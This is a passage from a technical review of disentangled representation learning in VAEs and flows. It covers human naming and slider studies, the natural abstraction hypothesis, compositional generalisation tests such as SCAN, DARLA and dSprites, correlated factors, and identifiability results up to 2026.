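Ross and colleagues also tried a more conventional test, in which participants looked at an image and guessed whether one unit's value was low, medium or high, with the help of latent traversals or sample images. The test did not reliably distinguish the models. On Sinelines with sample images, people answered 81% of questions correctly for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors.

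The students' comments explain why. They matched pictures by eye without trying to work out what the unit meant, and the autoencoder's samples were sometimes so alike that matching was easy. Some of the true factors, such as rotation, are hard to match by eye, because an angle near zero looks almost the same as one near a full turn. The layout also mattered. People had trouble with horizontal position when a traversal ran from left to right, but judged vertical position almost perfectly. Papers in this field usually show units as static rows like these, so readers may misjudge even a well-disentangled unit.

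### Do people choose the same names?

The students who tried the MNIST models could type a name beside each slider. The five who used models with five units agreed most on names for the semi-supervised model. Four of them called one unit "number", "digit" or "class", and several described another as rotation or skew. Few named any of the autoencoder's units. The students named β-TCVAE's units more often but agreed less on the names. For one of these units, one student wrote "thickness", another wrote "closedness", and two others wrote a pair of digits that the unit seemed to change into each other.

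The control that people named most consistently was the one that Ross and colleagues had trained with labels. People can therefore recognise a familiar concept when a model isolates it, but the result doesn't show that unsupervised training will isolate it.

Higgins and colleagues ran a larger naming test on the β-VAE they had compared with macaque neurons. They showed 300 people traversals of 11 units and offered 16 descriptions, such as age, smiling and hair length, plus "none of the above". On average, 32.1% chose the most popular answer for a unit, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% across the units and exceeded 30% for six of them.

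People therefore agreed far more than chance, but for a typical unit, fewer than half chose the most popular name. Some of the disagreement was between close alternatives, such as eye size and eye distance. In other cases, people split between gender and hair length, or between age and hair density. Such a unit may combine both properties, and each person may have named the one that stood out.

Researchers who inspect traversals can also disagree with a disentanglement score. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) retrained several models on dSprites and obtained almost perfect results on the original β-VAE score. By eye, however, only about two of the five units looked well learned, and even those might have been entangled. In the slider task, by contrast, human judgement broadly followed DCI and MIG.

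### Later studies of control

Even clear units can be hard to use if there are many of them. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to match target faces using between one and ten sliders. The sliders controlled StyleGAN2, which generates realistic faces, along directions found by applying PCA to its internal codes. Unlike Ross and colleagues, the researchers did not display the remaining distance to the target, because people can follow that number without paying attention to what each slider does.

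Each additional slider raised the number of actions by an estimated 19% and the number of switches between sliders by 27%. With more sliders, people were also less accurate, took longer and found the individual sliders harder to interpret. The tasks always progressed from few sliders to many, so practice should have helped with the larger sets. Small preview images along each slider reduced the number of actions, but there was no evidence that the previews made people faster or more accurate. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at once.

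These directions were not fully disentangled, and people might be able to use more sliders if they were clearer. In the study by Ross and colleagues, the semi-supervised model's completion rate on MNIST fell only from 73% to 71% when the number of continuous units rose from five to ten. Even so, the original β-VAE for CelebA had 32 latent units, far more than anyone has shown people can handle together.

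*GANravel* (2023) tested an interactive tool that lets users adjust an image generator's directions until each changes only the intended property. Participants succeeded in every task, judging by the resulting images. This approach can refine a concept but not discover one, because users must already know which property they want.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have a more general reason to ask whether different learners find the same concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, summarises John Wentworth's research agenda, whose main claim is that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

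An abstraction here is a short summary of a system that keeps whatever affects things far away from the system. A gear contains many moving atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that most physical systems have such summaries, that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different kinds of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. If all three claims are true, an AI system would probably have an internal counterpart to a concept such as "tree", and people could specify what they want in terms the system already uses.

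The match between β-VAE units and macaque neurons fits the third claim, because a small network and a brain are very different learners, but it covers only a few properties of cropped, frontal faces. Agreement between β-VAEs trained with different seeds is weaker support, because Higgins and colleagues used UDR to select networks that agreed with one another. In the naming tests, which bear on the second claim, people only partly agreed with one another.

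Some evidence also counts against treating a β-VAE's units as natural abstractions. Zietlow and colleagues changed the direction of the axes that β-VAEs learned by adding faint patterns to the images, without changing the underlying factors. A natural abstraction, as a summary of what matters far away, should not depend on such details. A β-VAE is also trained to keep whatever reduces pixel error most, so it may drop a small object, however important that object is to the rest of the scene.

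Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested convergence more broadly in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They recorded the responses of 162 vision models, most of them not VAEs, to 22,248 photographs of objects. From the similarities between these responses, they extracted 50 dimensions per model, each measuring how strongly every photograph expressed some property. They then matched each model's dimensions with those of every other model and scored how consistently each dimension recurred, where 0 means chance and 1 a perfect match. The highest score was 0.54, compared with a typical value of 0.84 for repeated runs on the same model.

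People judged whether the photographs that ranked highest on each of 1,059 of these dimensions had a concept or an appearance in common. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least widely shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most widely shared. Models with more shared dimensions also better predicted neural activity in the macaque inferotemporal cortex and people's judgements of similarity. Architecture, training objective, training data and size did not explain which models had more shared dimensions.

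This supports both convergence and a link with human concepts more directly than the β-VAE experiments do. Human choices may still explain part of the result, because people had collected the training images and arranged the test photographs into 1,854 everyday categories. The convergence was also incomplete, since dimensions peculiar to one model contributed about as much to its similarity structure as the widely shared ones. Much of what each model represents therefore has no close counterpart in the others.

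Erik and colleagues criticise the agenda's progress, research methods and relevance to alignment. One difficulty for the hypothesis is that people divide the world differently across languages, cultures and academic fields, even though their brains are much alike. One reply is that the world contains a fixed set of abstractions, and people's values only determine which ones they use. The experiments with faces, digits and objects don't settle this, because they tested for concepts that people could already name or could recognise on sight.

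## Tests on new combinations, other tasks and realistic images

People who know what "white" and "suitcase" mean can picture a white suitcase even if they have never seen one. If latent units work as concepts in this sense, a model should be able to recombine them, and other systems should be able to use them for new tasks. Two DeepMind papers from 2017 reported that β-VAE units could be used in both ways. Later experiments controlled more strictly which images the networks were trained on, and found that well-separated units often fail on new combinations.

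### Attaching words to latent units

In *SCAN*, Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues (2017) attached symbols to the units of a trained β-VAE. Their images came from DeepMind Lab, a 3D game environment. Each image showed a room containing a hat, an ice lolly or a suitcase. The object, the wall and the floor could each be any of 16 colours, giving 12,288 combinations.

After the β-VAE had learned from these images without labels, a second VAE learned to convert a symbol, such as "cyan wall", into a mean and a standard deviation for each of the β-VAE's units. The training objective heavily penalised a symbol's distribution for giving little probability to the code of any example image, so the distribution had to cover all the examples. If the examples shared only a wall colour, the units for wall colour got a small standard deviation and the others stayed near the prior. To draw a picture for a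 symbol, SCAN samples every unit from these distributions and passes the result to the β-VAE's decoder, so any property the symbol doesn't specify varies at random.

Higgins and colleagues tracked this process for the symbol "cyan wall". After five similar examples, the symbol fixed the values of six units. As they added more varied examples, the number fell to four and then to two units, which represented the wall's hue and brightness.

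SCAN was trained on 133 of 18,883 possible concepts, with ten images each, and tested on 50 others. A separate classifier judged whether the generated pictures matched the symbols. SCAN also learned three operations for combining concepts: AND, IN COMMON and IGNORE. For example, "blueberry" IN COMMON "bluebell" should give the concept of something small and blue. The table shows accuracy when the model received the new symbol directly and when it built the concept from familiar ones.

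| Model | New symbol | Built from familiar concepts |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, β = 53 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| SCAN, entangled units, β = 20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| SCAN, entangled units, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| JMVAE | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| TrELBO | 0.69 | 0.37 |

JMVAE and TrELBO are earlier models that learn a joint code for images and symbols. Comparing SCAN across values of β is more informative than comparing it with these models, because the versions of SCAN differed in their visual code. The scoring was lenient on colours, since a colour counted as correct if it was among the classifier's top three predictions.

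Most of the test concepts were new only to the part of SCAN that handled symbols. The group withheld 300 of the 12,288 full combinations (about 2.4%) from the β-VAE. SCAN drew one of these, a white suitcase with a blue wall and a magenta floor, correctly in most samples.

### Transfer to new surroundings

Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, tested whether an agent that sees through a β-VAE copes better when its surroundings change. The agent learned in two stages and then took a test:

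1. A β-VAE learned from images of the environment, without rewards.
2. The researchers froze the encoder, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to act on its codes.
3. The agent faced a changed environment without further training.

In DeepMind Lab, the agent gained a point for picking up a can or a balloon and lost one for a hat or a cake. During the second stage, cans and hats appeared only in a green room, and the test put them in a pink one. In another task, a robot arm reached for an object. One test changed the camera angles and object colours, and another moved the agent from a simulation to a real arm.

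Higgins and colleagues report a median improvement of 2.7 times over ordinary agents. (They also give it as 270.3%, which would strictly mean 3.7 times.) An otherwise identical agent with an entangled β-VAE transferred significantly worse. When they varied β, the disentanglement and transfer scores had a correlation of 0.6.

Varying β also changes how much detail the code keeps. In DeepMind Lab, the disentangled model used 20 of its 32 units and the entangled one used all 32, so part of the benefit may come from discarding details that the agent might otherwise have overfitted to. Fine-tuning the encoder during the second stage harmed transfer in every task with the learning algorithm A3C, but an agent using another algorithm, DQN, did very well, and the group could not explain why.

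The β-VAE had already been trained on images of every object in both rooms during the first stage, so the DeepMind Lab test measured whether the agent's behaviour, rather than its vision, carried over to a new combination.

### Leaving out one combination or a whole range

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) distinguished three tests that earlier work had often treated as one. They trained standard VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and Shapes3D with some images removed, then tested how well the models reconstructed the missing images. In a harder version for dSprites, a model received two images and had to change one property of the first to match the second. The table gives that model's loss (lower is better).

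| Test | Images left out of dSprites | Reconstruction of missing images | Loss in the harder task: training images | Loss in the harder task: missing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | Ellipses in one corner, at certain sizes and angles | All models succeeded | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Recombination to range | Every square in the right half | All models failed | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | Every shape in the right half | All models failed | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

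A model can pass the element test without having concepts. An ellipse in the same corner at a slightly different angle looks almost the same as the missing one, so the model can rely on similarity, which Montero and colleagues call interpolation. A harder test leaves out every square in the right half. This removes 122,880 images, a sixth of dSprites, so each missing image loses most of its close neighbours. The model has still seen squares on the left and other shapes on the right, so a person would expect it to handle squares on the right. Montero and colleagues suspect that when SCAN succeeded with the white suitcase, it was passing the easier element test.

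The pattern was the same on Shapes3D, and more disentangled models did no better. When they failed, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while disentangled models drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder alone, with the true factors as its code. It failed the range test too, so even a perfectly disentangled code was not enough.

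#### Errors in the encoder

Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, tested whether the encoder gives unseen combinations the right code. They used the image-changing task because it produces highly disentangled codes. When squares on the right were missing from training, the encoder gave those images codes that overlapped with those of familiar images, usually with the right position but the wrong shape. Encoders trained with labels to output the true factors made the same kind of error.

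The original β-VAE test on unseen small squares did not reveal this problem, because a classifier can identify the factor that paired images share even if the encoder gives both images the wrong codes.

The models succeeded when the two factors affected different parts of the image. They could reconstruct a new pairing of floor colour and wall colour, because each colour can be read from its own pixels. Shape and position both affect the same pixels, so a model has to learn how they interact. Montero and colleagues conclude that their models had learned to recognise the factors without learning how the factors produce an image.

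Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, reached similar conclusions with 17 approaches and more than 2,000 models. They measured how well a network could predict the true factors of an image, using R² as a percentage, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Unlike Montero and colleagues, they use "interpolation" for a test that withholds values in the middle of a range, such as medium-sized hearts when the training images include small and large ones.

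Schott and colleagues tested new combinations by keeping only about 30% of the images for training. The β-VAE scored 99.6 on Shapes3D but 0.1 on dSprites. They suggest that Shapes3D is easier because the floor, walls and object stay in roughly the same places, which fits the explanation based on separate pixels. The dSprites test withheld combinations of position and rotation, so shape is not the only factor that causes poor results.

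When Schott and colleagues limited rotation to less than 90 degrees, so that a square looked different at every angle, the β-VAE scored only 4.3 on the dSprites combinations missing from training. These combinations were learnable, since a network trained with labels and given each pixel's coordinates as extra input scored 99.1.

#### Work since 2023

Later results are mixed. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) trained classifiers on VAE codes to recognise new combinations of familiar features. Accuracy was essentially at chance on dSprites and MPI3D, but reached nearly 30% above chance for some models on Shapes3D. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) points out that the earlier negative studies all used VAEs with one number per unit, and argues for representing each factor by a vector.

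Another approach divides the image into objects and gives each object its own code. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that Slot Attention, a model of this kind, clearly succeeded on the Shapes3D test that disentangled VAEs had failed.

Disentangled codes can help a great deal when a system is given them directly. In *Independent Density Estimation for Compositional Generalization*, Liu and Cao (2025) let each word in a description predict the value of every unit, then gave more weight to the more certain predictions. For "blue ball", the word "blue" determines the colour unit and "ball" determines the shape unit. The method chose the right object for every unseen description in two simulated environments, while a small model based on CLIP, a system for matching images with text, scored 68.8% and 57.9%. The simulator supplied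 the factors in these tests, so the method did not have to do the difficult work of extracting them from pixels.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) summarises the literature as showing a benefit in some settings and no necessary connection in others. In August 2026, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* still called the relationship unclear.

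### Learning visual puzzles from fewer examples

Disentanglement has helped more when the task is new but the images are of a familiar kind. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste et al., 2019) uses puzzles like those in some intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the network chooses among six answers. In every row, one to three factors stay constant. For example, the objects in each row might share a colour while their size and position vary.

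The group trained 360 VAEs on modified versions of dSprites and Shapes3D, then trained 3,600 networks to solve visual reasoning puzzles using the VAEs' codes. Networks given more disentangled codes learned the puzzles from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues had found no reliable gain in sample efficiency when classifiers only had to recover the factors. The results probably differ because the puzzles require comparing pictures. If colour has its own unit, that unit keeps the same value across a row of pictures with the same colour, whereas in an entangled code every unit may change.

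Most of the VAEs reconstructed their images well, so van Steenkiste and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the codes arrange information. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) repeated the Shapes3D experiment with VAEs trained on pairs of images and again found a benefit, but only when the reasoning network had seen few examples. Neither study withheld combinations of factors, so the faster learning they found is compatible with the failures Montero and colleagues found.

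### When factors go together

In most photographs, unlike the standard test sets, some factors are correlated, and this can make an entangled code cheaper.

Suppose that in a set of images, large objects are nearly always far away. Let size and distance each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.95 between them, and suppose that errors in either harm the reconstruction equally. A VAE could give each factor its own unit with a noise variance of 0.05. The average squared error would be 0.05 for each factor, or 0.10 in total. Each unit would add −½ ln 0.05 = 1.50 nats to the KL term, or 3.00 nats for both.

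Alternatively, the VAE could use one unit for the combination u = (s + d)/√2, which has a variance of 1.95. The decoder would then give every object the distance that usually goes with its size. Ignoring the difference, (d − s)/√2, adds an error of only 0.05. That leaves an error of 0.05 for u, which costs

½ ln(1.95/0.05) = 1.83 nats.

The total error is still 0.10, but the code uses 1.16 fewer nats. With β = 4, this improves the objective by 4.66 nats. A traversal of this unit would make objects grow as they recede, and no setting would produce a large object nearby.

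If the network needs more precision, it can encode the difference in a second unit. This code can match the accuracy of the aligned code while using 1.16 fewer nats, because the sum and the difference are independent, as the prior requires. The aligned code encodes size and distance, which are dependent, and their total correlation is exactly the extra 1.16 nats.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*. If the true factors are correlated and the prior treats the units as independent, a disentangled code cannot reach the best possible likelihood, so training favours entangled codes. They also trained existing methods on correlated data and found that the learned codes reflected the correlation despite the penalties meant to separate factors.

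Träuble and colleagues could correct trained models with a small number of labels. The example suggests why a few can be enough. If the network has one unit for the sum of size and distance and another for their difference, it has kept both factors, and a handful of images with known size and distance would determine the linear map that recovers them. If it has only the unit for the sum, labels cannot restore the difference it discarded.

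*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that a network cannot encode correlated factors accurately in independent parts of its code, even when every factor is labelled. It proposes a training objective that requires conditional independence instead. For example, among objects of the same size, the size unit should give no information about the distance unit. This allows the two units to be correlated over the whole dataset but penalises a size unit that also responds to distance.

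Correlations in the training data can also affect a model's output on new images. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) tested models on combinations of colour and shape missing from their training images. On Shapes3D, the baseline models usually reproduced the colour but often produced the shape paired with that colour in training.

### From rendered scenes to photographs

The MPI3D dataset, which Gondal and colleagues introduced in 2019, made it possible to test disentanglement on photographs with known factors. In each photograph, a robotic arm holds an object. The images vary in the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and the arm's position along two axes. The dataset covers all 1,036,800 combinations of these factors and also comes in rendered versions, so Schott and colleagues could compare photographs with simulated images of the same scenes.

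They also made CelebGlow, a set of 216,000 faces that vary in smile, age and hair colour. The faces look more natural than the images in dSprites, but they are not photographs, because a generative model generated them. The table gives R² as a percentage for a β-VAE and for an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) trained with labels. The β-VAE's scores come from a small network trained with labels to predict the factors from the β-VAE's code.

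| Images and model | Random split | New combinations | Values in between | Values beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: β-VAE | 99.9 | 99.6 | 90.8 | 34.4 |
| Shapes3D: CNN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 48.9 |
| CelebGlow: β-VAE | 68.4 | 43.7 | 66.2 | 43.5 |
| CelebGlow: CNN | 95.4 | 75.9 | 86.9 | 57.9 |
| MPI3D, rendered: β-VAE | 79.9 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| MPI3D, rendered: CNN | 99.5 | 23.0 | 18.0 | −26.0 |
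| MPI3D, photographs: β-VAE | 79.4 | −6.2 | 10.9 | −9.9 |
| MPI3D, photographs: CNN | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |

On MPI3D, the β-VAE lost nearly all its accuracy whenever the test images differed systematically from the training images. Photographs were not much harder than renderings. Schott and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the scene, because the network has to find the arm before it can identify the object's colour, and parts of the object can be hidden. Three methods that learn from pairs of related images also did poorly on new combinations of MPI3D photographs, scoring between −16.6 and 10.7.

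When one factor took a value outside the training range, the networks usually predicted the other factors well but gave a value for that factor too close to its training average. Across datasets and tests, models with higher DCI disentanglement tended to predict the factors better (correlation 0.63), but they did worse overall than networks trained directly with labels.

More data helped with only some of these problems. Pretraining a 50-layer network on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of ordinary photographs, raised its score on MPI3D photographs from 22.0 to 54.1 for values beyond the training range, but its score for new combinations fell from 26.3 to 23.8.

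Photographs of people add correlations that nobody designed. When Higgins and colleagues trained SCAN on CelebA with all 40 attributes as symbols, it learned usable meanings for many of them. For example, it could vary skin tone continuously, although the pale skin label was only yes or no. But some attributes, such as sideburns, didn't match any of the β-VAE's units. SCAN also learned to associate "attractive" with young white women, and less with men, especially older men with darker skin.

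## Assumptions that make the factors recoverable, 2020–2026

On photographs of a robot arm, β-VAEs no longer recovered most of the factors when the test images differed systematically from the training images. Better networks might fix this, but only if the images determine the factors. An identifiability result shows that they do when the data meet certain conditions.

If two models meet the conditions and both reproduce the data distribution exactly, the result guarantees that each factor in one corresponds to a single factor in the other. The factors may come in a different order, and each may have its own scale. For example, a model that records a head's angle and one that records the cube of that angle count as the same solution, but a model that records a mixture of angle and brightness doesn't.

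The 2019 impossibility theorem shows that, without further assumptions, infinitely many mixtures of the factors fit the data equally well. Researchers have ruled out these mixtures either by giving the model information beyond individual images or by restricting how the factors can produce an image.

### Learning from more than single images

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) introduced iVAE, which adds an observed auxiliary variable, such as when a video frame was recorded or the sound that accompanies a picture. The model assumes that the factors are independent among images with the same value of this variable.

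Suppose the variable records whether a photograph was taken by day or by night. By day, head angle and skin brightness both have a variance of 1. By night, the variance of brightness rises to 4. If a code rotates the two factors by 45 degrees, its units are uncorrelated by day but have a correlation of 0.6 by night. The rotated code therefore breaks the assumption, while the true factors satisfy it.

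To make the factors recoverable, the auxiliary variable has to change more than their means. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes an iVAE in which this variable shifts each factor's mean but leaves every variance at 1. After a rotation, the factors are still independent Gaussians with shifted means, so this version can't distinguish the original factors from the rotated ones.

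The guarantee also applies only to an ideal model. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists what iVAE needs: a decoder that can represent any function, an encoder that can match the true distribution of codes, infinite data, and training that finds the best possible solution. With photographs, nobody can check whether the factors are independent given the variable unless they already know the factors.

#### Pairs of images

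A second image can take the place of the auxiliary variable. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, point out that it is easier to collect pictures of different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses. Their method needs to know which factor the images share. Locatello, Poole and colleagues removed this requirement in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. Their model, Ada-GVAE, needs only pairs in which some factors have changed and others have not. On dSprites, it works as follows:

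1. A program draws a heart, then draws a second heart with a new scale and horizontal position. Shape, rotation and vertical position stay the same. The network isn't told which factors changed, or how many.
2. The encoder gives each image a mean and a standard deviation for each of ten latent units.
3. For each unit, the program calculates the KL divergence δ between its two distributions. If both have σ = 0.1 and the means differ by 1.2, then δ = 1.2²/(2 × 0.1²) = 72. Suppose the unit for horizontal position has this value, the unit for scale has δ = 50, and the others are near 0.
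4. The program sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest δ, here 36. It treats every unit below the threshold as shared and replaces its two distributions with their average.
5. The decoder redraws both images, and training maximises the usual β-VAE objective for the pair.

Averaging penalises many rotated codes. Suppose two units mix horizontal and vertical position by a rotation of 30 degrees, and only the horizontal position changes. The units then have δ = 54 and δ = 18. Because 18 is below the threshold of 27, the program averages the second unit even though it encodes part of the change, so the decoder draws both hearts in the wrong place.

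The rule can also fail on a disentangled code, although Locatello and colleagues write that it always gives the correct number of changed factors for such a code. If the mean for scale had differed by only 0.6, the δ for scale would have been 18, and the program would have averaged scale even though it had changed.

Their theorem covers a simpler case, in which the factors are continuous, the pairs are unlimited and the number of changed factors is known. For any fixed set of shared factors, the model must keep shared and changed factors in separate parts of the code. Comparing different sets then isolates each factor. For example, if some pairs share shape, rotation and vertical position, and others share shape, scale and horizontal position, the comparison isolates shape because it is the only factor in both sets.

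Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs of images from five datasets and compared them with 9,000 models trained on single images. Their adaptive methods consistently scored higher on DCI disentanglement than the unsupervised ones, usually with β = 1. They could also choose good models without labels by picking those with the lowest reconstruction error on the pairs. Results were better when fewer factors changed within a pair. Telling a model which factor had changed generally helped if it was the only one, but did harm if others had changed too.

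This is weak supervision because nobody labels the images, but something has to ensure that the two images in each pair share factors. In these experiments, a program used the true factor values to ensure this. Neighbouring video frames might provide such pairs naturally, although a moving camera can change nearly everything at once.

#### Successive video frames

SlowVAE, from *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020), assumes that most factors hardly change from one video frame to the next, while a few occasionally change a lot. Rotating the latent axes makes these changes less sparse. If one factor changes by 1 and another stays fixed, the absolute changes add up to 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both units change by about 0.71, and the total is about 1.41. Giving sparse changes a higher probability therefore favors the original axes.

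The paper proves that the factors are identifiable up to their order and sign, and reports evidence of sparse changes in natural scenes. Researchers can therefore partly check the assumption, at least for properties they can track, such as an object's position.

Despite the guarantee, trained models don't recover the factors reliably. In experiments by Zietlow and colleagues, SlowVAE outscored β-VAE on dSprites but not on Shapes3D, where it lost most of its score because of faint patterns in the images. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* itself calls for a better understanding of what happens when a model's assumptions don't match the data.

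### Restricting how factors change an image

The second approach uses only unlabelled single images. Simon and colleagues credit Luigi Gresele and colleagues with its first theoretical framework, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), from 2021. IMA assumes that, in the process that generated the images, each factor changes an image in a direction at right angles to the changes from every other factor. VAEs tend to learn decoders with this property because they add noise to each latent variable separately.

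The IMA contrast measures how far a decoder departs from this condition:

C = Σᵢ ln ‖Jᵢ‖ − ln |J|.

Here ‖Jᵢ‖ is the length of the Jacobian column for unit i, and |J| is the volume the columns span. C is zero when the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. In the earlier example with gains of 3 and 1, the aligned decoder has C = ln 3 − ln 3 = 0. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives two columns of length √5 and C = ln 5 − ln 3 = 0.51.

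With equal gains, C is zero at every rotation, so recovering the factors requires another assumption besides orthogonality. According to Simon and colleagues, the original work on IMA showed that it rules out spurious solutions in specific nonlinear settings.

Also in 2021, Horan, Richardson and Weiss studied a stricter condition called local isometry, under which small steps in the code move the image by the same distance in every direction. Two codes that satisfy it can differ only by a rigid motion, such as a rotation or reflection. That reduces the problem to linear ICA, which can find the right axes if the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian.

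Local isometry is too strict even for dSprites. Moving a large square by one pixel changes more pixels than moving a small one, so the effect of position depends on scale.

#### Codes with a few allowed values

Another restriction, introduced in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu et al., 2023), limits each unit of the latent code to a short list of allowed values. The paper's model, QLAE, replaces the encoder's output for each unit with the nearest value on that unit's list. The aim is to make the network give each value a constant meaning.

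Restricting each unit to a short list of values discourages rotation. If two units can each take the values −1, 0 and 1, their combinations form a grid of nine points, and rotating it by 45 degrees would require five values per unit instead of three. But a network could assign the nine combinations to images in a scrambled order, so the restriction alone doesn't guarantee recovery.

The case for quantised codes is therefore mainly experimental. In *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024), Baykal, Kandemir and Unal compared QLAE with their own model, FactorQVAE, in which all units share one list and a total correlation penalty discourages dependence between units. QVAE is the same model without the penalty. The table shows DCI disentanglement scores.

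| Model | Shapes3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| FactorVAE | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| QLAE | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| QVAE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| FactorQVAE | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The quantised models also had lower reconstruction errors than β-VAE and FactorVAE on all three datasets. Their advantage in disentanglement is less certain on MPI3D, where FactorVAE scored highest on another measure, InfoM (0.40, against 0.33 for FactorQVAE). Even on Shapes3D, FactorQVAE's traversals of floor colour left out orange. Baykal and colleagues conclude that models are still far from acceptable disentanglement in difficult scenes.

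### Functional orthogonality

Simon and colleagues extended IMA in 2026 with two identifiability results. Both assume that the factors change the image in orthogonal directions, and that varying several factors together has no effect that couldn't be predicted from varying each separately. Each result then adds a condition on how the factors are distributed:

- **Independent factors.** The factors are identifiable if at most one is Gaussian, as in linear ICA.
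- **Dependent factors.** The factors are identifiable if each has a bounded range and every combination of values is possible, however rare. Altitude and temperature, for instance, are correlated, but a heated room can exist on a mountain.

The second result is more unusual because most earlier theory relied on independence. Its proof rescales each factor to run from 0 to 1, so the possible codes fill a cube. Orthogonality means two solutions can differ at any point only by a rotation or reflection combined with stretching along the axes. Because both solutions fill the cube, faces must map to faces, so at the edges the rotation can only swap or reverse axes. The condition on joint effects extends this restriction to the interior. In two dimensions, for example, a square turned by 45 degrees no longer fits its original outline.

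To test the theory, Simon and colleagues generated artificial data from three, six or nine factors, using functions built to satisfy the orthogonality condition. They then trained 720 normalising flows, half with a penalty on the IMA contrast and half without. All fitted the data about equally well. The flows without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent.

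The experiment supports the theory but doesn't show that photographs meet its conditions. Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as a definition of a meaningful factor, not a property to verify in a dataset. Their results are compatible with the 2019 theorem, which concerns arbitrary data, because they apply only to data generated in a restricted way. They nonetheless present the results as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible.

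Even simple images can violate the condition. If a long ellipse slopes upwards to the right, moving it right changes nearly the same pixels in nearly the same way as moving it down. Horizontal and vertical position therefore don't have orthogonal effects, even though people would call them separate factors. dSprites contains tilted ellipses, although they are less elongated than this.

The condition on combinations is easier to examine, but a finite collection of photographs can't show that a missing combination is impossible.

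### Entropy-ordered flows

Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, applied the same penalty to photographs. They distinguish between a method that recovers the factors of the true process and one that only learns the same features in every training run, both of which can be called identifiability. They aim for the second, since nobody knows the true process behind natural images.

EOFlow is a normalising flow whose training objective adds the independent mechanism analysis (IMA) contrast with weight λ. Calculating every column of the Jacobian would be too slow, so each step uses one random column per image. Training takes about 2.5 times as long as for an ordinary flow.

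A flow has as many latent units as the image has pixel values, or 2,352 for CelebA photographs reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. After training, Galperin and Köthe rank the units by entropy, which increases with the average of ln ‖Jᵢ‖ and so measures how strongly each unit changes the image. They prove that a linear EOFlow gives the same solution as PCA.

A feature counts as stable here if it changes the images in sufficiently similar directions in two training runs. The table compares stability with a score for how well the units match CelebA's labelled attributes, and with DCI scores on two standard datasets.

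| Model | Stable features, CelebA | Attribute score, CelebA | DCI, dSprites | DCI, Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOFlow, λ = 1 | 121 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| EOFlow, λ = 0.1 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Flow without the penalty | 0 | 0.00 | – | – |
| FactorVAE | 15.7 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| β-TCVAE | 10.3 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| β-VAE | 9.7 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| PCA | 653 | 0.52 | – | – |

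With longer training, the number of stable features at λ = 1 rose to 154. The VAEs had only 32 units each, so about half of FactorVAE's units were stable, compared with 5% of the flow's. More units might not have helped the VAEs, since Galperin and Köthe found at most about 20 meaningful features in them regardless of code size.

Stability isn't a good guide to whether features match human categories. PCA had by far the most stable features. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 improved the attribute score but removed most of the stable features. The results on dSprites and Shapes3D were also mixed.

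Some EOFlow features are easy to recognise, such as head pose and the direction of the eyes. The most local feature changed only about 3% of the pixels, although the objective did not reward locality. To test whether such features came from the network's design, Galperin and Köthe shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way and retrained the model. When they reversed the shuffle in the results, they saw the same local features, including glasses. This is good evidence that the features come from the photographs and the penalty, since the network had no information about which pixels were neighbours.

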